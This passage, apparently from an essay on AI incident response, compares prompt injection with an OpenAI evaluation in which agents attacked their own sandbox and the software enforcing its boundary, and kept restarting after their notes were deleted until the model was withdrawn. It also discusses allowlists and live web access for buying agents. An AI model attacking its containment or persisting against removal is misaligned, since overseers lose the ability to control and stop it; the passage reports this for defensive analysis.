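Eradication differs more. After an injection, responders can remove the hostile text, but at OpenAI there was no outside source to remove. Deleting the agents' notes in early July did not keep them from starting again, so OpenAI had to stop the evaluation and withdraw the model.

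The incident also provides little evidence of how often an ordinary agent would attack its own sandbox, because these models ran with reduced safeguards on a test that asked them to exploit flaws. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, using its production software and system prompt cut attacks on infrastructure during the same test more than a hundredfold. The allowlist in the eBay experiment only had to refuse a tool call, but OpenAI's agents attacked the software that enforced the boundary, so defending against them requires several independent barriers.

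Developers can remove live internet access during training because they can save the material in advance. A buying agent that compares suppliers' current prices has to read live pages, so its owner can't remove its access.
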